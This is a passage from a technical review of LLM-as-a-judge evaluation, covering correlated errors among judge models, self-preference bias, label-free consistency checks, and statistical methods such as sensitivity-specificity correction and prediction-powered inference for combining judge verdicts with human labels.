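The meta-evaluator named the experts' overall winner in all but one case, although it differed from them on a quarter of the 200 finer judgments. A weighted total can still give the same winner despite several errors when one side is well ahead, as EvalAgent usually was. The experts preferred EvalAgent in 159 of the finer judgments (79.5%), called 21 ties (10.5%) and preferred the rival in 20 (10%). A program that always chose EvalAgent would therefore have matched the experts on about nine more judgments than the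 meta-evaluator did.

The figure for overall winners, 39 out of 40, needs the same correction. In the study's main results, the meta-evaluator chose EvalAgent over this rival in 35 or 36 of 40 pairs, depending on which model had written the evaluations. The program that always answered "EvalAgent" would probably have matched the experts about that often. So 39 is a good result, but only a few pairs better than that program would get without reading the evaluations.

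Zhou and colleagues say the scores on plans were low because those criteria are subjective. This is hard to reconcile with the experts' near-perfect agreement, unless their few disagreements were mainly about plans. The meta-evaluator was also not fully consistent, giving the same verdict across three runs in 76.3% of cases. On this evidence, a developer could use the meta-evaluator to choose between two systems of clearly different quality, but not to tell whether a particular plan needs more work.

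### Checking the checker

A model that checks a judge can also be wrong, so it needs validation, and so does any model used to validate it. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, calls this an infinite monitoring chain and considers it inevitable whenever nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to trust the experts.

In practice, researchers have people validate the final checker. ScaleEval relied on seven students, and the meta-evaluator on three experts. This is still indirect validation, one level higher, with all the same weaknesses. Defenders can reply that it takes much less human work at that level, because once people have validated a checker on 120 comparisons, it can check any number of judges without people labeling each judge's output.

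The reply holds if the checker stays accurate on new tasks. ScaleEval is meant for tasks without human labels, and its developers later used it for role-play, science questions and general knowledge, which the students had not assessed. Its agreement with the students ranged from 67% to 83% across the four areas they did assess, so assuming a figure for a new area would be risky.

A large panel of checkers may offer another way out of the regress. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that when jurors decide independently and each is right more often than not, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. A large enough panel of models that met these conditions would therefore need little validation. Researchers can measure whether models' errors are independent.

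### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured it with nine judges from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main experiment, the judges read pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "A man is playing guitar on stage" implies "A man is making music", contradicts "The stage is empty" and does neither for "The man is famous". Checking whether a summary follows from an article is a similar task.

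A second dataset, SNLI, has the same task, and in a third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each, split equally among low, moderate and high disagreement between people. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the MNLI items. To see whether they were wrong on the same ones, Kohli marked each error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, then correlated the judges' lists for all 36 pairs. If the judges' errors were independent, the correlations would be near zero, but they averaged 0.391.

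A formula from survey sampling converts this correlation into a number of votes. Suppose there are k judges, each judge's errors have variance s², and every pair of judges has correlation r. The variance of the panel's average is then s²·(1 + (k − 1)·r) / k. The average of n independent judges would have variance s²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

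With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so n = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. With five such judges, n would already be 1.95, and adding more could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or 2.56.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if each judge had been just as accurate but their errors had been independent. He calculated how often each judge gave each label for each correct label, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, and then simulated independent votes at those rates. On MNLI, the simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, while the real majority was right 72.0% of the time. Differences in difficulty explained less than a seventh of the gap, even when he sorted the items into ten levels instead of three.

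The table also includes results for RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice does not depend on a human vote.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
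| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was never more accurate than its best member. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because identifying the best judge requires the correct labels, and the best judge on one dataset was not always the best on another. A panel does protect against picking a bad judge, but it isn't as accurate as Condorcet's theorem seems to imply.

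The plan to show people only the disputed items would also miss errors that all the judges share. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If the judges had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A person who reviewed every disputed item would have read the other 681 and still missed the 29.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the panel was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. Having the judges reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike and the panel less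 accurate. All but one of the methods that weight judges by their estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The exception did better on some datasets but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI.

The study's main weakness is that it treats the human majority's answer as correct on three datasets. If 49 people choose "neutral" and 47 choose "contradiction", nine judges that answer "contradiction" are counted as making nine correlated errors, although nearly half of the people agree with them. This happened on MNLI, where all nine judges were marked wrong on 51 items, 36 of them from the third on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. The 94% figure is therefore too high to be a realistic target.

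Still, disputed labels cannot account for the whole effect. The panel was worth 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has no human majority to dispute. By the same formula, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so people's labels were less alike than the judges'.

### The same errors across companies and designs

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had already found shared errors on a much larger scale. They collected 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company had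 more similar errors. Errors also coincided more often when both models were more accurate, so better judges may be worse at catching one another's mistakes.

The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15, and they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15. The judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 of the weaker model's answers correct, four too many. Suppose also that a stronger model is right on 90 questions, and that it and the judge are both right on 78 and give the same wrong answer on five. The judge marks 83 of the stronger model's answers correct, seven too few. The measured gap between the two models is therefore 19 points, while the true gap is 30.

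Kim, Garg and colleagues found that every judge they tried overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating tended to be worst for models from the judge's own company. Each judge only supplied an answer key, so it could not notice when a model's solution was better than its own, as a judge that reads full solutions might. The danger is greatest when a new model is better than all the available judges, because they may all mark its correct answers wrong.

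Even a different kind of evaluator makes many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-labelled items. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On all seven sets with graded ratings, the evaluators agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

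The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of the seven sets, 84 in total, and checked the three language-model judges' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies matched Jev's confident errors almost as often, at 94.8%.

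This matters for any scheme in which one model passes its doubtful verdicts to another. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such schemes, with a decision model handling the confident cases and a language-model judge handling the rest. Even with a cut-off chosen using the correct labels, the best scheme beat the best single evaluator by only 2.7 points. The main benefit was lower cost, since on most sets a scheme that started with a decision model matched the best language-model judge for less than half the price.

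Some of the shared "errors" may again be disputed labels. Seventy-two of Jev's confident errors came from sets with several raters per item, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of them. The same doubt affects *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), a study in a field where even specialists find grading hard. In the study, GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly it had covered each step of the court's reasoning.

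Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 among the judges but only 0.09 among the students. Each judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but follow a pattern of their own. The students' alpha understates their agreement, since they gave mostly 4s and 5s and were within one point of each other 87% of the time. When nearly all ratings are high, alpha can be low even if raters mostly agree.

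Such closely bunched ratings also limit how well any judge could have done. If 0.09 is taken as the reliability of one student's scores, then by standard measurement theory the average of three students' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even a judge that knew the true quality of every analysis would be expected to correlate with that average at only √0.23, or 0.48, which makes the best judge's 0.33 more respectable. The study shows that the judges share something that these students did not, but it can't show whether that is a bias or a better ability to recognize thoroughness.

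### Self-preference

A checking model may be too lenient when it assesses its own output or that of a closely related model. Self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own output higher than its quality deserves, is easy to mismeasure because a strong model that often prefers its own responses may be right. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) illustrates the problem.

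The study compared the average scores that ten recent judges gave their own texts and other models' texts. GPT-5.5 scored its own texts 0.86 points higher and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences between the texts.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for quality by comparing only answers that seemed equally good. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. The study treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

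Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers measured bias as the rate at which a model chose its own answer both times, minus the rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of 22.9 points against itself. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

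These results depend on the two models that decided which answers were equal. Their scores correlated at only 0.658, and three human experts' groupings matched the models' on 79.8% of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample. If both scoring models overlooked a merit in LongCat's answers, LongCat's preference for its own answers would count as bias.

A better control is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the difference is +2. The subtraction cancels out the answer's quality, but not errors that the outside judges share.

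In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to four families of open models from 2024. Each family's answers came from a smaller or larger model than its judge, so no judge evaluated its own answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, almost exactly its average for the other families, so it looked impartial. But the other three judges gave Yi's answers only 42.1%. Yi's answers were relatively weak, which had hidden a bias of 7.6 points. With this correction, all four judges favoured their own families, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

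The bias averaged 6.7 points, which can change the order of closely ranked models. In a snapshot of the top ten models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular ranking, eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models were smaller than that. Predictability may explain part of the bias, since text from a judge's own model family was easier for it to predict. Controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

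Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest that uncertainty explains much of the self-preference found in earlier studies. A model that gets a question wrong is often unsure which of two answers to it is better, and may pick its own by chance. They therefore replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model and checked whether the judge's preference changed. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of being the better one, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the difference was still 22.9 points. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the findings remained statistically significant.

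Self-preference therefore seems to be real but smaller than it appears in raw comparisons, and its direction varies between models. Keeping a model from checking its own family is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help with the errors that Claude and Gemini share.

### What consistency can show without labels

Some mistakes can be detected even when nobody knows the right answers. If two judges disagree about which response is better, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of the items, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so the worse judge is wrong on at least 15%. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this logic to build an alarm. The user states how accurate the judges must be, and a program checks whether any possible answer key would allow all of them to meet that requirement. If none would, the alarm goes off, and as long as a correct key exists, at least one judge must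 have fallen short.

His example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 and by the MT-Bench authors. One grader chose response A 5 times, chose response B 10 times and called a tie 10 times. The other chose A 4 times, chose B 18 times and called a tie 3 times. Suppose the user requires each grader to be right on more than two-thirds of the true As, of the true Bs and of the true ties.

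The second grader chose A only four times, so it found at most four true As, and the key can contain at most five. By the same reasoning, the key can contain at most four ties, because the second grader chose three, and at most 14 Bs, because the first grader chose ten. These limits add up to 23 items, but there are 25, so the totals alone show that at least one grader must have failed.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm also sounds when graders are required to be more than 50% accurate on every label, but his published counts are consistent with an answer key under which both graders meet that requirement. The graders agreed on A three times and on a tie three times. If those six verdicts are right and the other 19 items are all Bs, the first grader is right on ten of the 19 and the second on 18, so both are above 50% on every label. The method is sound, but it needs a stricter requirement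 to prove anything in this example.

A single judge's verdicts can also be inconsistent. Awuni and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. The position of the responses must have influenced the verdicts, because random variation alone cannot explain a rate that high. If a judge picks the better response with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. The researchers could establish this without human labels.

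Consistency checks, however, don't reveal which of two disagreeing judges is wrong, or whether the question the judges are answering is worth asking. Most importantly, the checks depend on disagreement, which correlated errors make rarer. When nine judges give the same wrong label, as they did on 29 of Kohli's items, the checks can't detect the error.

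## The case for combining model evaluators with human labels

Kohli found that adding more judges does little to correct the errors they share. But if people label a random sample of the outputs, researchers can measure how often the judge errs on that sample and adjust its results on the rest. Epidemiologists can similarly estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some infections and raises some false alarms, as long as somebody has measured both kinds of error.

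Human labels provide information that a model judge's verdicts cannot, however many are collected. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that if a judge tends to choose longer answers, its comparisons alone cannot establish whether longer answers are better or the judge is biased towards length. A few trusted labels can test this. Of the fifteen judges tested, the cheap ones had a strong bias towards length and the most capable had none, so each judge has to be checked.

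### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge marks each reply from a support chatbot as good or bad. Its sensitivity is the share of truly good replies that it marks good, and its specificity is the share of truly bad replies that it marks bad. The replies it marks good are a mixture of good ones it recognised and bad ones it wrongly accepted:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

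Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. "True" here means true according to the human labels, so errors in those labels carry over into the corrected rate.

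Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, and it passes 72% of 1,000 replies. The corrected pass rate is (0.72 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.5, or 64%. At that rate, the judge accepts 576 of the 640 good replies and 144 of the 360 bad ones, which gives the observed 720. It is right about the 576 good replies it accepts and the 216 bad ones it rejects, or 79% of all replies, but its reported pass rate is still eight points too high.

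The same judge then grades a second chatbot, which gives only 200 good replies in 1,000. The judge accepts 180 of the good replies and 320 of the 800 bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of 50%.

| | First chatbot | Second chatbot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 64% | 20% | 44 points |
| Pass rate according to the judge | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| Judge's agreement with the truth | 79% | 66% | |

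The gap halves because subtracting one observed rate from another cancels the last term of the second equation, leaving the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.5 here. This multiplier, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

The judge's agreement also fell by 13 points, although its error rates stayed the same, because the second chatbot gives more bad replies and this judge is worse at recognising those. Its agreement could range from 60% to 90% depending on the system it grades, so a figure measured on one system is a poor guide to its agreement on another. This judge also overstates any true rate below 80% and understates any above it, which makes weak systems look better than they are and strong ones look worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that scores were compressed in the same way when they used one model's answers to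 grade others.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge six older models. The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The correction also extends to scales with more than two grades, but researchers must then estimate how often the judge gives each grade for each true grade, which requires more labels.

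### Uncertainty from the human sample

Nobody knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, because both come from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues therefore use a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from small adjustments, it rests on this variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here p is the judge's pass rate on n outputs, θ is the corrected rate, q1 is sensitivity and q0 is specificity. People labelled m1 outputs as good and m0 as bad to estimate q1 and q0. The first term in the brackets covers chance variation in the outputs that only the judge graded, and the other two cover uncertainty about specificity and sensitivity. The sum is divided by J², so a weak judge makes the interval much wider.

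Suppose the judge has graded 10,000 replies from the first chatbot, and people have labelled 200 more, 128 as good and 72 as bad. The corrected 95% interval is 64% plus or minus 10.7 points, or about 53% to 75%. About 97% of the variance comes from the human sample, so having the judge grade another million replies would barely narrow the interval. An interval based only on the judge's verdicts would be 72% plus or minus 0.9 points, which is much narrower but excludes the true value. In simulations with a slightly better judge, Lee and colleagues found that such judge-only intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

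### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. It measures how far the judge's average is off and subtracts the difference. For the first chatbot, it might go as follows:

1. The judge grades 10,000 replies and passes 72%.
2. People label 200 more replies, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge grades those too.
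3. On these 200 replies, people pass 65% and the judge passes 73%, so the judge overstates the rate by 8 points.
4. The researcher subtracts 8 points from 72% and reports 64%.

The result is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the 200 replies are a random sample. The same steps work for average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

A poor judge can add more noise than information, so a refined version called PPI++ gives its verdicts a weight, λ:

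estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human labels, and for this judge it is about 0.56. With 200 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, the methods give intervals of these widths:

| Method | 95% interval |
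|---|---|
| Human labels only | ± 6.7 points |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | ± 10.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 6.3 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ± 5.6 points |

The first correction does worse here than using the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence that about 64% of the replies are good. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the first correction.

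The advantage of the sensitivity-specificity correction is that it stays unbiased when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Suppose a team has labelled only replies from the first chatbot and wants to score the second, whose replies the judge passes 50% of the time. Subtracting the same 8 points gives 42%, more than double the true 20%. The sensitivity-specificity correction gives the true value, (0.5 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5 = 20%.

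Both methods are still uncommon. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough fixes such as combining several prompts.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, using human labels to correct the judge's verdicts can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. A team that would need 1,000 labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge, however many verdicts it provides.

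The theorem assumes that the human labels and the judge's verdicts are all yes-or-no, and that people label a random sample. It also assumes that the correction is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, and that it uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions. "No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model passes. This comparison makes most sense when judging a task is about as hard as doing it, for example when the judge answers a question itself and uses its answer as the key.

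The proof has two steps. The first starts from the correlation, ρ, between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the same outputs. The verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in the labels. Unlimited verdicts can remove the uncertainty due to that share, but only more human labels can reduce the rest. The judge therefore multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). PPI++ reaches this limit, and Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method can beat it. For the judge and the first chatbot above, ρ² is 0.29, so the factor is 1.4, and 200 labels combined with the verdicts give at most the precision of about 280 labels alone.

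The second step shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half under the theorem's conditions. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. The judge has made ten mistakes, the same as the number of wrong answers. At best, all ten mistakes are false alarms, so the judge flags every wrong answer along with ten correct ones. Half of its flags are wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8. If some of the mistakes are missed errors instead, the correlation is lower. A judge that accepts everything also makes ten mistakes, but its verdicts carry no information. For a model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly, the best factor rises to 1.98, but it never reaches 2. The full proof covers every other combination of error rates.

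The savings can be much smaller. If a judge grades two-choice questions using its own answers as the key, and the new model correctly answers every question the judge does plus some others, the savings factor is at most 1.125. In experiments with models from 2024 on the multiple-choice test MMLU, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models graded the far weaker Llama-2-7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it stayed below 2, though it came close for some models. The theorem holds even for a judge that agrees with people 99% of the time, so high agreement does not help by itself.

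Larger savings are possible when the judge is better at judging than the model is at the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises from 2 to 4. A judge can have this kind of advantage when a strong model grades a cheaper one, when developers have trained a specialised evaluator, or when answers are easier to check than to produce, as mathematical solutions were for GPT-4o in JudgeBench. The limit is most restrictive when a new model is better than every available judge, which is also when people most want to know how good the model is.

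### Reusing labels for another model

The theorem concerns the number of labels needed to evaluate one model. A team that compares ten models could save far more labels by measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and applying the correction to all ten. The shared correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

Suppose two chatbots both give good replies 60% of the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.6 for the first and 0.5 for the second, because the second's bad replies sound more confident. It passes 70% of the first chatbot's replies and 74% of the second's. If the team corrects both figures with the first chatbot's error rates, it gets 60% and 68%. The correction doubles the false gap from four points to eight because it divides by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0.5 for the first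 chatbot.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. Two judges graded answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. A comparison using shared error rates put the wrong model ahead, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. In a simulation with a weak judge (J = 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other), correcting with shared error rates gave worse results than not correcting at all.

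Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval is far from zero, the models should not share a correction. An interval that includes zero suggests that they can, but a small sample could miss a real difference. This check requires human labels for every model, which reduces the saving. Once a judge's error rates prove stable across a group of models, a team can reuse them in later evaluations of that group.

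### Deciding which verdicts to trust

These corrections fix the average but don't change individual verdicts. A company that wants to know whether a particular reply was good needs to know which verdicts to trust. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) has the judge decide only when it is confident enough, and guarantees how often the accepted verdicts will match human preferences.

The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people. People have already labelled a few hundred pairs of responses, and the judge gives a preference and a confidence level for each pair. The method starts with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and uses the pairs above it to calculate the highest plausible value of the judge's true rate of disagreement with people, allowing for the small number of pairs. If that value is below 15%, the method lowers the threshold slightly and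 repeats the calculation. It keeps the last threshold that passes. The method guarantees, with a probability the user also chooses (90% in the experiments), that at least 85% of the judge's verdicts above this threshold will match people's. The remaining 10% covers the chance that the labelled pairs were unrepresentative.

The number of pairs the judge can decide depends on how well its confidence predicts agreement. Jung and colleagues found that models were badly overconfident when asked to state their confidence as a number. The researchers instead prompted the judge five times, each time simulating a rater with a few examples of preferences from a different person or a different set of questions, and averaged the results. Confidence was low if the simulated raters disagreed.

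One method uses human-labelled pairs to set a confidence threshold for each model judge. If a cheaper judge's confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest model also falls short, the method gives no verdict. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of pairs when it had to judge them all. With a target of 85% agreement, a sequence of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decided 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the decisions. When GPT-4's threshold was chosen without allowing for chance, it met the target in only 54.4% of runs. The method's guarantee formally requires the labelled pairs to resemble the new ones, but it also held in a test where the two sets came from different models.

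People could label the pairs that the judges leave undecided. Of 10,000 pairs, people would label about 3,680 and the judges the rest. If the judges exactly met their target and the human labels count as correct, about 91% of the final labels would be right. Human effort would also go where it is most useful, since people disagreed with one another more often on the undecided pairs.

The guarantee holds on average over the accepted verdicts, so the judge could still make one kind of error confidently every time. Dorner and colleagues add that abstaining can distort a comparison between systems. If one system's bad answers are harder to judge than the other's, dropping the undecided cases will raise the first system's score.

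### A workflow for business agents

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a workflow at Meta that uses human labels continuously. The agents being judged answer customers on behalf of businesses. Whether "we ship to that address in three days" is correct depends on the business, so the judge must have that business's catalogue and policies. When a conversation fails, Meta also needs to know whether the model made a mistake or the business never supplied the information, because Meta is responsible for fixing only the model's mistakes.

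The judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation separately, and the reviewer cannot see the judge's label. If they agree, that label is final. If they disagree, a more senior reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them. Each disagreement may lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a change to the judge.

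Luo and Gao measure the judge by its "net detection rate", which is the same quantity as Youden's J. If it is 0.55, a true improvement of ten points shows up as 5.5. They prefer it to agreement because it does not change merely because failures become rarer. The audits, which covered live conversations, gave these results:

| Audit | Failures by the model | Missing business information |
|---|---|---|
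| First | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Final | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Human comparison, final audit | 0.61 | 0.55 |

At the first audit, the judge was no better than chance at detecting the model's failures. No formula could have corrected its results, because the correction would have involved dividing by almost zero. Discovering the problem and improving the judge helped.

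The combined workflow was also more accurate than the judge or people alone at deciding whether the agent had completed the customer's task. For one agent, the judge alone was right 75.6% of the time, people alone 67.9%, and both together 82.1%. For a second agent, the figures were 75.0%, 75.0% and 81.7%. Human review also improved. Tests with known labels led to more than 70 reassignments of reviewers, and on one product an investigation raised the share of failures identified in the labels from 58% to 80%.

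These are observations from one company, without confidence intervals or a control group. The judge, the guidelines and the reviewers' training all changed in the same period, so nobody can say which change helped. In the ten weeks after the main period of improvement, most measures stayed flat, and the judge's rate for missing information fell by 0.07. The workflow can also miss errors, because a conversation that the judge and the first reviewer both mislabel never reaches the senior reviewer.

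### Cost, scarce experts and changing rubrics

If people must label a sample anyway, it could be simpler to report only the human results. Lee and colleagues work out when this is better than using a judge with the sensitivity-specificity correction. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected judge to beat the human labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

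PPI++ largely avoids this problem because it can reduce the judge's weight towards zero when the judge is poor, but it often reduces the number of human labels needed only modestly. To measure the first chatbot's pass rate to within two percentage points, a team would need about 2,200 human labels without the judge and 1,600 with it. Avoiding about 600 labels justifies the extra statistical work if each takes a specialist ten minutes, but hardly does if each takes a few seconds. A judge can also do things that a small human sample cannot, such as find the worst replies among thousands. For that purpose, the human labels mainly serve to check whether the judge's verdicts are informative, and one or two hundred can be enough to show that a judge is close to guessing.

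Expert labels may be unavailable however much a team can pay. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared language models with expert judgment on business decisions, warns that adding newer models will become steadily harder as the organisation loses access to the experts who took part, and that a second group would give different numbers. Statistical methods cannot replace absent experts, but they can make better use of those still available. A team could ask them only about cases on which the model evaluators are unsure, or have trained non-experts label a larger sample and use a few expert labels to correct for their errors. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any imperfect rater, including crowd workers, so the limit on savings also applies to trained non-experts. Reusing old expert labels for a new model is cheaper still, but it risks the failure that Fiedler found.

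When a rubric changes, labels made under the old one reflect an outdated standard. If a company decides that replies must include a refund deadline, replies that people labelled good may now be bad, and the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity no longer apply. Luo and Gao say that researchers must re-estimate the net detection rate after any change to the guidelines, the product, the customers' requests, the judge's prompt or the underlying model. For a team that revises its rubric every week, re-estimating the rate could cost more than the evaluation is worth.

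Splitting the rubric into separate questions reduces the relabeling needed when the rubric changes. If one judge checks only for the refund deadline and that question changes, people need to relabel only that question, and the labels for tone and accuracy remain usable. Luo and Gao's system uses separate judges in this way and combines their verdicts by explicit rules. Some rubric changes are a benefit of human review, because disagreements between reviewers and the judge can reveal that a guideline was unclear. An agreement score measured under the old rubric also becomes outdated, and new labels are needed to measure by how much.

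## What an agreement score measures and what it hides

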